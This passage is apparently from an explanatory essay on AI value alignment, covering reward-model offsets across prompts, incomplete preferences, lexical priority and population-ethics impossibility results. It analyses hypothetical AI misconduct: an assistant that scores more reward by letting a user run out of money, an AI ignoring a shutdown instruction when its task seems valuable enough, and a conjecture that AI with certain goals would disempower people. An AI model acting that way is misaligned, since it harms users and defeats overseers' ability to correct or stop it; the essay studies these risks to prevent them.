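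Comparing answers across the prompts isn't enough either if people always choose the food answer. Raising the food scores would then always improve the fit, so the best offset would be infinite. This would be a problem for poverty and plenty, where nearly everyone agrees. The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose the other way, so it can infer only the direction from a unanimous class ranking.

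Reward-model data are far from meeting the condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with public chatbot rankings, in which 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. When developers train a reward model, they typically compare each answer only once, so *N* answers give *N*/2 comparisons. With 40,000 prompts and one pair of answers for each, the graph consists of 40,000 unlinked pairs, which leaves 39,999 free offsets by Holmes's count.

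Kaufmann and colleagues point out the same problem between whole subjects. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. Their method estimates how strong each preference is from signals such as how quickly people choose or how much they agree. Using agreement improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3 percentage points, while response times were of little use. But they say their method has the same limitation. It can show that people prefer one poem to another more strongly than they prefer one program to another, but it can't show how poems compare with programs, as with Holmes's cakes and animals.

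Researchers sometimes fit unlinked groups together anyway. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers tasks from nine sectors of work, but compares the first task in each sector only with the first task in the others, the second only with the second, and so on, which produces 20 unlinked groups. One calculation fits all the scores at once, with a penalty on the sum of their squares, and the penalty alone determines how the groups compare. It gives every group the same average, as the method of Jiang and colleagues does, so this routine statistical precaution has the same effect as Armstrong's rule. The paper's analysis of how coherent and strong the preferences are avoids the problem by using only comparisons within groups.

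*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) recommends checking the graph for disconnected or nearly disconnected groups, and fitting the scores with several kinds of penalty to see whether the results agree. The first check would have revealed the gap between poverty and plenty, which the leftover error in Armstrong's fit could not.

### When does the missing offset matter?

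An assistant that only chooses among answers to the prompt in front of it doesn't need the offset. In the standard training method, developers reward high scores but penalise the language model for moving far from its starting behaviour. Zhao derives the best possible result for each prompt. The probability of answer *y* is proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where π₀ is the starting probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding *c*(*x*) to the scores multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to one. If the two food answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 73% in both columns of the table. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation.

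Comparing assistants by their average reward over many prompts is also safe if they all answer the same prompts, since the offsets then add the same amount to every average. If the mix of prompts differs, the offsets can change the ranking. Suppose two assistants always give the better answer, but one gets 90% weekend questions and the other gets 90% food questions. With the first column of scores, they average 0.95 and 0.55. With the second, they average 1.25 and 3.25, so the order reverses even though neither assistant's answers have changed.

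An offset affects a choice only if the options lead to different classes, as with poverty and plenty, so the more worrying case is an agent that influences which prompt comes next. Suppose an assistant manages someone's money for months and collects a reward for each answer. With the second column, its best answer is worth 3.5 if the person can't afford food and 1 if they are planning a weekend, so it would gain 2.5 per answer by letting them run out of money. The same human choices also fit the first column, under which it would lose 0.5 per answer by doing so.

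Developers more commonly use scores across prompts to choose training data. They may generate answers to thousands of prompts and keep only the highest-scoring answers, so the data includes more answers to prompts with high offsets.

### The network's guess

A trained reward model gives definite scores to answers to different prompts, because one network scores them all. A very simple reward model shows where the offset comes from. It gives an answer 2 points for containing concrete steps and *b* points if the prompt mentions money. Both answers to the food prompt get the *b* points, so *b* cancels out of every comparison and people's choices can't determine it. It keeps its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. The 2 points do come from people's choices, but only from choices between answers to the same prompt. When the model scores a food answer with concrete steps above a weekend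 answer without them by 2 + *b*, the 2 is generalised from those choices, while the *b* depends only on its starting value and any penalty. A large network mixes the two, and it is hard to tell from a score how much of each it contains.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how good such guesses are. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used six reward models to select the top 30% of answers from the whole pool. The selected answers' human ratings averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, while a random selection would average 2.83 and a perfect one 3.73.

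They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, which removed most of the differences between prompts. This adjustment is close to Armstrong's equal-average rule. It made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, even though the ranking of answers within each prompt hadn't changed. In the worst case, it replaced half of the selected answers, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

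Three of the six models were trained only on paired choices, which did not determine their offsets. These models lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points, while the three trained on ratings lost between 0.07 and 0.15. The networks' estimates of the offsets were therefore useful even where no comparison supported them, and they seem to depend on processing the answer together with the prompt. Across prompts, the models' average scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.40 to 0.58, but these correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same general instruction.

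Even so, the guesses can be badly wrong. On a related set of prompts, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. A developer who relied on those differences would favour some prompts for reasons the raters didn't share. A fixed cut-off score doesn't transfer well either. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the first set kept 46% to 60% of those in the related set.

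### Training the offset

The direct remedy is to give the network evidence about the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a small reward model on the same answers. All three learned from the differences between ratings within each prompt. One also learned each prompt's correct average rating, another learned averages shuffled among the prompts, and the third learned no averages. With the larger of two network sizes, the version with correct averages selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than the version with none, and 0.111 higher than the shuffled version. It was slightly less accurate than the version without averages at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). The usual test of a reward model compares only answers to the same prompt, so developers relying on it would have picked a worse version for selecting data.

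These gains are modest, and a preliminary test found no difference between language models trained on data selected with and without the offsets. But the comparison with shuffled averages is convincing because it rules out that any extra training target would have helped.

Other attempts to make scores comparable have brought no clear improvement. *Poolwise* includes a reward model whose developers trained it on signs of user satisfaction so that its scores would be comparable across prompts. The answers it selected had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those selected by the ordinary models. The best of several methods for recalibrating finished scores gained 0.024 points, which was within the margin of error.

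The definition of calibration also matters. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then compared each answer's score with its rank among the answers to the same prompt. For most of the prompts the scores and ranks didn't match, and the size of the mismatch varied between prompts. Replacing scores with ranks would remove the mismatch, but it would also give every prompt the same average, so a very helpful set of answers would look no better than a useless one. This is another form of the commenter's objection to Armstrong.

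### Comparing answers to different prompts

One could also ask people to compare answers across prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that nothing in the Bradley–Terry model requires both answers to have the same prompt, and that mixing prompts can produce more accurate labels. Their reasoning starts from the assumption that people make more mistakes when two answers are almost equally good. If Δ is the true difference in quality and β now stands for the annotator's skill, the label is correct with probability

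1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Two answers from the same language model to the same prompt tend to be similar. If the difference in their quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, about 67.5% of labels will be correct. Multiplying the variance by ten raises this to about 84%.

Comparing answers across prompts adds variation, because some prompts get better answers than others. If the prompts' averages also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the total variance doubles and the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. The general theorem is that labels across prompts are on average at least as accurate as labels within prompts. It requires the distribution of answer quality to have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape for every prompt, though its centre and spread may differ. It also requires accuracy to rise with the difference in quality, but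 by less and less.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that people judge a given difference equally well within a prompt and across prompts. People can easily choose the better of two weekend plans, but it's harder to decide whether a decent weekend plan is a better answer than a slightly confused guide to food banks. Two people might not even understand that question in the same way.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues can't settle this, because their annotators were existing reward models, with deliberate errors added, rather than people. They trained new reward models on 40,000 comparisons of answers from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the annotating model scored the pick. Models trained on comparisons between answers to different prompts made higher-scoring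 picks than models trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

Comparing answers across prompts helped most when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. The researchers scored ten answers per prompt and trained reward models on the middle two. These models were often nearly useless, and adding comparisons across prompts improved them a great deal. It made little difference when the researchers paired the best answer with the worst instead. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the middle pairs, so the problem probably arises in ordinary training too.

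This is good evidence that comparisons across prompts can improve choices within a prompt. It is much weaker evidence about the offset, because each choice in the test was among answers to the same prompt, where offsets cancel. The annotating models also used their own scores to compare answers across prompts. If developers trained those models in the usual way, the models' offsets were guesses too, and the new reward models learned to reproduce them.

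The 40,000 comparisons also can't link all 80,000 answers, which would take at least 79,999 comparisons, so the network still has to generalise. But it now does so from better evidence. In the simple model above, *b* no longer cancels when an answer to a prompt that mentions money is compared with an answer to one that doesn't, and a few hundred such comparisons would be enough to estimate *b*.

### Prompts are not worlds

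The analogy with Armstrong's problem holds mathematically, but a reward model scores how good an answer is, whereas a utility function scores how good a world is. An excellent answer to someone who can't afford food deserves a high helpfulness score even though their situation is terrible. Giving every prompt the same average would be roughly correct for the related set of prompts in *Poolwise*, where people's average ratings hardly varied, but giving poverty and plenty the same average would be plainly wrong.

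Calibrating helpfulness across prompts would therefore not make the money-managing assistant safe. Suppose people honestly rate its advice on finding food as more helpful than its weekend plans. A perfectly calibrated reward model would give the food advice a higher score, so the assistant would still score higher by letting the person go hungry. Making it safe would require a separate score for the person's situation, which ratings of answers don't provide.

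A single prompt can also cover both classes of worlds. For example, a prompt might ask which of two societies is better off, with one answer describing plenty and the other describing poverty with a good safety net. People can compare these answers directly, and their choices would provide data on the offset between the two descriptions. How the network generalises would again determine whether an agent applies that offset when its own actions could make people poor.

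## Can conflicting preferences always be put into one function, and should they be?

Nearly everyone can compare poverty with plenty, but other comparisons are harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. The two countries may be good and bad in such different ways that she neither prefers one nor considers them equal. A utility function must still assign each a number. Mathematicians can say exactly what is lost when it does, but people disagree about whether an AI should use such a function anyway.

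### One function or several

With finitely many worlds, any complete and transitive ranking can be represented by a utility function. One such function gives each world the number of worlds it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every world that B is at least as good as, so A's count is at least as high. If A is strictly better, its count is higher, because A is included in its own count but not in B's. Conversely, every utility function produces a complete and transitive ranking, because the order of numbers is complete and transitive.

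One can fill the gaps in a ranking without reversing any stated preference by choosing an order for two unranked worlds, adding whatever follows by transitivity, and repeating this for the next unranked pair. For the two chains of four worlds, this procedure can produce any of the 70 strict rankings mentioned earlier.

The finished utility function doesn't show which comparisons the person made and which the builder added. The builder can't mark a missing comparison by giving two worlds the same number, because equal numbers mean the worlds are equally good. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that any two real numbers can be compared, so utilities can't represent incomparable options.

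A set of utility functions can represent conflicting preferences. World A is at least as good as world B if every function in the set gives A at least as high a score as B. If one function scores A higher and another scores B higher, the two worlds are unranked. For the eight worlds, two functions are enough.

| World | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Needs met, much social connection | 10 | −4 |
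| Needs met, some social connection | 8 | −6 |
| Needs met, little social connection | 6 | −8 |
| Needs met, no social connection | 4 | −10 |
| Extreme poverty, good safety net | 3 | 3 |
| Extreme poverty, fair safety net | 1 | 1 |
| Extreme poverty, weak safety net | −1 | −1 |
| Extreme poverty, no safety net | −3 | −3 |

The functions agree about social connection when needs are met and about safety nets in poverty. They disagree about all sixteen pairs of one needs-met world and one poverty world, so the set leaves those pairs unranked, as the two opening statements do.

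The same method works for every preorder. Each world X gets a function that assigns 1 to the worlds at least as good as X and 0 to the rest. If A is at least as good as B, every function that assigns 1 to B also assigns 1 to A. If A is not at least as good as B, B's function assigns 1 to B and 0 to A.

A set of functions can also express partial knowledge of the offset. Suppose someone's answers put the offset between plenty and poverty between 3 and 10 on the chain formula's scale. If the set has one function for each offset in that range, all the functions rank the needs-met world higher in 13 of the 16 pairings. The other three pairings are undecided: poverty with a good safety net against the needs-met worlds with little or no social connection, and poverty with a fair safety net against the needs-met world with no social connection.

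One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function. This rule can leave some gambles unranked even when it ranks all the worlds. If the offset is between 8 and 40, every function ranks every needs-met world above every poverty world, so the ranking of worlds is complete. But consider the earlier reform, which turns little social connection into much but has a probability *p* of leaving everyone in poverty with a good safety net. Under a function with offset *d*, the reform has a higher expected utility than no reform if *p* is below 4/*d*. The reform is therefore better under every function if the risk is below 10% and worse under every function if it is above 50%, but in between the answer depends on the function. Someone who can rank every world may still have no view on such a risk, although expected utility theory requires her to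 have one.

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms, in a passage quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Lederman cites many economists who dropped completeness and kept most of the other axioms, including Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, and Evren and Ok. The main approach for gambles is the one described above, which uses a set of functions and takes the expected value of each. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) also takes this approach, and generally needs infinitely many functions.

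Lederman objects to this approach with the example of a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping her present fruit and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping it and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin flip between the trades gains her, on average, one apple and one orange. If one function counts apples and another counts oranges, both favour the flip. But she will end up with one trade or the other, and she prefers neither to what she has.

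Lederman therefore proposes that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. He proves that, when preferences have enough gaps of this kind, his principle and some other plausible assumptions conflict with the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change which is better. Preferences represented by a set of expected utilities always satisfy independence, so anyone who represents preferences this way has to reject Lederman's principle.

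How serious this is depends on how often the choice comes up. A consumer who accepts a hundred such flips has a more than 99.9% chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges, so the averages are a good guide for an AI that makes many small trades. Lederman's objection is much stronger when a society risks mass poverty, because it can't repeat that gamble a hundred times.

### No amount of good outweighs hell

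Some people give absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If there are finitely many worlds and the outcomes are certain, one utility function can represent this view. It only has to give every world that contains a hell a lower number than every world that doesn't.

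With infinitely many possible worlds, a single utility function may be unable to represent even a complete, consistent ranking. Suppose suffering and good both vary continuously, and less suffering always takes priority over more good. Each level of suffering then needs its own interval of the number line to rank the amounts of good within it. The number line cannot fit that many non-overlapping intervals, because there are uncountably many levels of suffering and any set of non-overlapping intervals is countable.

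Someone who refuses every risk of hell violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, even when comparing only three worlds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this axiom as the requirement that preferences vary continuously with probability. In its usual form, it means that if an excellent world is better than an ordinary one, and the ordinary one is better than hell, then some gamble between the excellent world and hell is exactly as good as the ordinary world. No such gamble exists for this person, because she prefers the ordinary world whenever there is any risk of hell, but prefers the excellent world when there is none.

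Making hell's number very low doesn't help. Let the ordinary world have a utility of 0, the excellent one 1 and hell −*M*. An AI accepts a probability *p* of hell if

(1 − *p*) − *pM* > 0, or *p* < 1/(*M* + 1).

With *M* at a million, it still accepts a risk of one in two million. Armstrong's class-ranking preference has the same limit, because with weight *w* the AI accepts any risk of mass poverty below 2/*w*, which is above zero for any finite weight.

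One function can represent a milder version of the view. Suppose a hell lowers a world's utility by 100, and all the good in a world, however much there is, adds less than 50. Then no amount of good makes up for a hell in the same world, but a small enough risk of hell can still be worth taking. People who take tiny daily risks of causing terrible suffering, for instance by driving, may hold only this milder view.

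One can represent the absolute version by giving each world two numbers, comparing gambles by the expected value of the first, and using the second only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues recommend this for a different problem, building an AI that shuts down when told to and is otherwise useful. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task because, if the values of obeying and of finishing the task are simply added, a valuable enough task can justify ignoring the instruction.

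That suits an instruction, which an AI can usually either obey or disobey. It suits mass poverty much less well, because almost everything a powerful AI does changes the risk of poverty slightly, so the second number would hardly ever affect the choice. If one policy has a 1.1 in a billion risk of mass poverty and another has a 1.0 in a billion risk, the AI must choose the policy with the lower risk, even if it leaves everyone without friends.

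Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another option: keeping some values within a fixed range and maximising the others. An AI with a 1% limit on the risk of mass poverty could still pursue social connection, but it would treat a 0.9% risk as no worse than zero risk. For poverty, a large finite offset seems better than either option, since every increase in risk would count but other values would still matter.

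### Would an AI fill the gaps itself?

Armstrong wants a utility function partly because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of goal when an AI modifies itself, and easier to transfer from one system to another.

The point about stability is a good one. An AI that maximises a utility function generally has a reason to keep it, because a successor with different aims would serve its current ones less well. But if an AI has no preference between the poor democracy and the secure autocracy, gaining one won't lead it to pick a country it now considers worse, so it has little reason to resist filling that gap.

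Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree with Armstrong about transfer. They note that a bare list of comparisons between possible histories would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations, and that utility functions are useful because they are compact. But they think other compact forms could serve the same purpose, such as several scores for each outcome, a range in place of a single score, or the CP-nets described earlier.

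An agent might even gain by filling the gaps in its preferences. Suppose it judges countries by two utility functions, one for political freedom and one for material security, and moves only if neither score falls. The countries are a poor democracy, a secure autocracy, and a better autocracy with a slightly freer press and better housing than the first. The agent is equally likely to start in the democracy or the first autocracy, and it gets at most one offer to move. If it starts in the autocracy, it is always offered the democracy. If it starts in the democracy, it is offered the better autocracy half the time. It turns down both offers, because the first move would reduce its security and the second would reduce its freedom.

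Before it knows where it will start, the agent could commit to accepting any offer of the better autocracy, and toss a coin to decide whether to accept the democracy.

| Where the agent ends up | Without the commitment | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autocracy | 50% | 25% |
| Democracy | 50% | 50% |
| Better autocracy | 0% | 25% |

The chance of the democracy stays the same, and 25 percentage points of probability move from the ordinary autocracy to the better one. Both functions favour this change. The agent also ends up with a complete ranking of the three countries, since the better autocracy comes first and the coin toss determines the order of the other two. If such opportunities are common, agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to fill them.

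This argument works only if the agent has a reasonable idea of which offers to expect. It also shows only that the agent needs a plan. The agent can follow the plan without coming to prefer either kind of country, since every move in the plan is between countries the agent doesn't rank, and it can make a new plan when the offers change. The obvious reply is that nobody could tell an agent following the plan apart from one with complete preferences.

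A better reason not to fill the gaps in a person's preferences this way is that the result depends on which offers the agent gets. If the better autocracy were available from the democracy only a quarter of the time, the agent would have to accept the democracy with a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2 to keep the odds balanced. Its ranking of freedom and security would then depend on how often visas are available rather than on how much anyone values either.

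According to an older argument, others can exploit an agent whose preferences have gaps. Bales and colleagues describe an agent with no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, a slightly improved B. It might swap A for B, pay ten cents to swap B for B+, swap B+ for A, and start again, ten cents poorer each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that the agent can refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up B+ for A, it won't accept B, so it loses ten cents only once. This answers the charge that gaps are irrational, though the agent has to remember what it has turned down.

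### Values without an exchange rate

The main argument that some gaps in people's preferences are real, and not just the result of failing to ask, relies on small improvements. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father, and you have time to save only one of them. You don't prefer either choice to the other. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not. If the two choices were equally good, the counselling would make saving your father better, so you ought to save him. Hardly anyone would think you ought to, which suggests that the choices were not equally good.

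The same thing happens with trivial choices. Someone torn between a picnic and bowling may still be torn after learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more.

A single utility function can't represent someone who has no preference between two rescues and still has none after one is slightly improved. If the function gives both rescues the same number, any improvement to one puts it ahead. If the numbers differ, the person had a preference from the start. A set of utility functions can represent this person. Suppose one function scores the father's rescue at 10 and the mother's at 9, another reverses the scores, and adding counselling to a rescue raises its score by 0.1 in both functions. The functions disagree about which rescue is better both before and after counselling is added to one of them.

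The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Bales and colleagues cite, argues that such options may be comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She calls it parity, a kind of rough equality. The difference between parity and incomparability matters to philosophers, but a single utility function can't represent either.

Defenders of a single function can reply that you may have an exact ranking without knowing what it is. Adding counselling doesn't change your mind because its benefit is tiny compared with your uncertainty about the rest. On that view, an AI should estimate the function and keep track of its own uncertainty. The example alone can't refute this, because a person who doesn't know her exact ranking would say much the same things as a person who has no exact ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences, and conclude that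 a utility function is at best an approximation of what people want.

Bales and colleagues also argue that people have finite minds and can't hold a preference about every pair among infinitely many outcomes. That is surely true, but people would fill many of these gaps if asked to compare the two outcomes.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a stronger objection, based on Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, anyone who builds one function must weight the values arbitrarily, switch between rankings in ways that violate transitivity, or leave some of the values out. The usual technical answer is to stop looking for a single best option and keep every option that no other option beats on every value.

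For poverty and plenty, that answer brings back the original fault, because no outcome ranks above poverty with a good safety net if nobody has compared the classes. Leaving them uncompared was supposed to prevent the AI from acting on a judgement the person hadn't made, but it also removes the AI's reason to avoid an outcome the person would hate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want gaps in an AI's preferences for two reasons. The first is faithfulness, because if someone hasn't decided between two careers, an AI that ranks them anyway may steer the person towards the higher-ranked one. The second is safety, because an AI that adds up its rewards across different instructions has a reason to steer the user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy, like the assistant that gained by letting someone run out of money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the AI should have complete preferences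 among futures with the same sequence of instructions, and none between futures with different sequences. It would then do its best with each instruction and gain nothing by changing which one it got.

The two opening statements have this structure, with preferences inside each class and none between them. An AI that left that gap unfilled would have no reason to push a society into poverty to build it a safety net, which is an improvement on Armstrong's default, but it would also have no reason to keep the society out of poverty. People want an assistant to be neutral when they are choosing their own instructions or careers, but not when the alternative is mass destitution. So the gap between poverty and plenty should be filled by asking people to compare the two, even if the gap between careers should stay.

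Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI with complete preferences might be made safe, for example by keeping it uncertain about its utility function, and that nobody yet knows how to engineer gaps in an AI's preferences at scale. They also observe that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular context, even if they won't do so in general. That would allow one function for a choice between two housing policies, for example, without requiring one for everything.

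### Principles that can't all be true

Filling gaps is also risky when the comparisons people do make contradict one another. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes his examples from population ethics, which asks how good it is for populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing to exist. One of them is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. With invented numbers for wellbeing, where anything above 0 makes a life worth living, it goes as follows:

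1. Start with 100 people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1. Everyone who already existed is better off, and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
2. Compare this with a population of the same size, 1,000,100 people, who are all at 2. If the group at the bottom was large enough, the equal population is at least as good, because it has no inequality and nearly everyone in it is better off.
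3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.
4. But the original 100 people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 3, whose lives are barely worth living.

Each step is plausible, but together they imply that the original population is better than itself, so no utility function can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people doesn't help, because people's answers come from the same principles.

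He proposes giving up some of the comparisons and leaving gaps. An AI would have to give up at least two of the four. If it dropped only the fourth, for example, the first three would still imply that the million people at 3 are better than the 100 at 100, which contradicts the fourth principle.

Alternatively, an AI could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of being violated. With a circle of six principles, that minimum would be 1/6.

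Many population ethicists would rather decide which principle to reject. Some accept that a huge population of lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into an AI while people disagree so much. That seems right for decisions about who will exist. But his alternative doesn't satisfy all the principles either. It leaves at least two of the comparisons they require undecided instead of reversing at least one, and the AI still has to act.

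Eckersley admits that the greatest difficulty with gaps is deciding what an AI should do when it faces one. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal or do research to break the tie, but he finds none of these ideal. Doing nothing is especially bad in a country where people are already hungry. An AI that uses probabilities has a more practical rule, which is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human.

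But uncertainty doesn't by itself rule out a single function. An AI that assigns 70% probability to one utility function and 30% to another, with both on a common scale, can maximise 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second, which is itself a utility function. The uncertainty matters when the AI can learn more before it acts. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned a person's utility function from 30 error-prone choices and could then act, do nothing or leave the decision to the person. A robot that used only its best estimate never left the decision to the person, while robots that tracked their uncertainty often did.

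Eckersley goes further and conjectures that powerful AI systems whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The simulation gives some support to the general idea, but the support is for an AI that is unsure of the person's utility function, and such an AI may still assume that the person has one.

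Eckersley argues for leaving some comparisons undecided because the principles about population contradict each other. That argument doesn't apply to the statements about poverty and plenty, which are consistent, so the missing comparison can be added without contradicting any other.

### People with several priorities

The last difficulty concerns the questions themselves. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges a decision rule by several priorities. In its main example, the rule decides which of two groups a runaway trolley should spare. The person wants the rule to save as many people as possible, save her family, and avoid disproportionate harm to some social groups. Each priority has its own complete ranking of rules and its own weight, but the person may have no way to resolve conflicts between them.

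Flanigan and Si's model keeps the evidence for each answer separate. Suppose a person gives numbers a weight of 0.5, family 0.4 and fair shares 0.1. If a thousand strangers are on one track and her mother is on the other, the evidence is 0.5 for the strangers and 0.4 for her mother. In another case, only fair shares matters, and the evidence is 0.1 against 0. A standard model such as Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, which is 0.1 both times, so it treats the two cases as the same. In Flanigan and Si's model, the person is torn in the first case because there is a lot of evidence for both answers, and close to indifferent in the second because there is hardly any for either.

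They prove that the standard models are a special case of theirs, in which nobody is ever torn or indifferent and every decision can be judged in isolation under each priority. Decisions often can't be judged in isolation. For example, suppose a rule determines whether Ana or Ben gets each of two equally useful goods, which are given out one at a time. Someone who cares about equality wants each of them to get one, so who she thinks should get the first good depends on who gets the second. Giving the first good to Ana is more equal in half of the possible cases and less equal in the other half, so equality cancels out when that decision is judged alone.

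Now suppose someone gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family loyalty 0.1, and Ana is their relative. Their answers show only a preference for Ana, so a standard method learns to give Ana both goods. That rule scores 0.1 by the person's own weights, while sharing the goods scores 0.95. More questions of the same kind won't help, because Flanigan and Si prove that such answers are consistent with almost any weight on equality.

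A single utility function over whole worlds, or whole rules, can represent a preference for equality. But someone who tries to learn the function from one small decision at a time can miss that preference. For example, an AI that asked only about individual households could fail to learn that people strongly prefer a society where nobody is destitute while others have plenty.

People are often torn between options. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each made three decisions about who should get a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, in at least one decision, and eight did in at least two.

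To see what happens when such people have to choose anyway, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with five priorities each. When torn or indifferent, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were then wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases. The worst cases matter most for an AI with influence over whole societies.

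Letting people say they were undecided usually made learning much faster. In one typical setting, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 when people always had to choose, even though their choices in that comparison fit the learner's model exactly, and 0.34 when the learner discarded the undecided answers. Whether people said why they were undecided made almost no difference. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

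Real people may not do as well as the simulated ones, who reported their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si warn that people might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of thinking, and that the gains may be smaller if the learner doesn't choose its questions carefully.

Both sides of the argument over gaps can use their result. Suppose a person accepts a 1% risk of mass poverty in exchange for much more social connection, refuses a 5% risk, and is torn at 3%. The first two answers imply an offset between 80 and 400 on the chain formula's scale. Someone who wants one function can treat the person's hesitation at 3% as a sign that the risk and the benefit nearly balance there, which suggests an offset of about 133. If the gap is real, the whole range can be kept, and the AI can leave the decision to the person when the risk is close to 3%.
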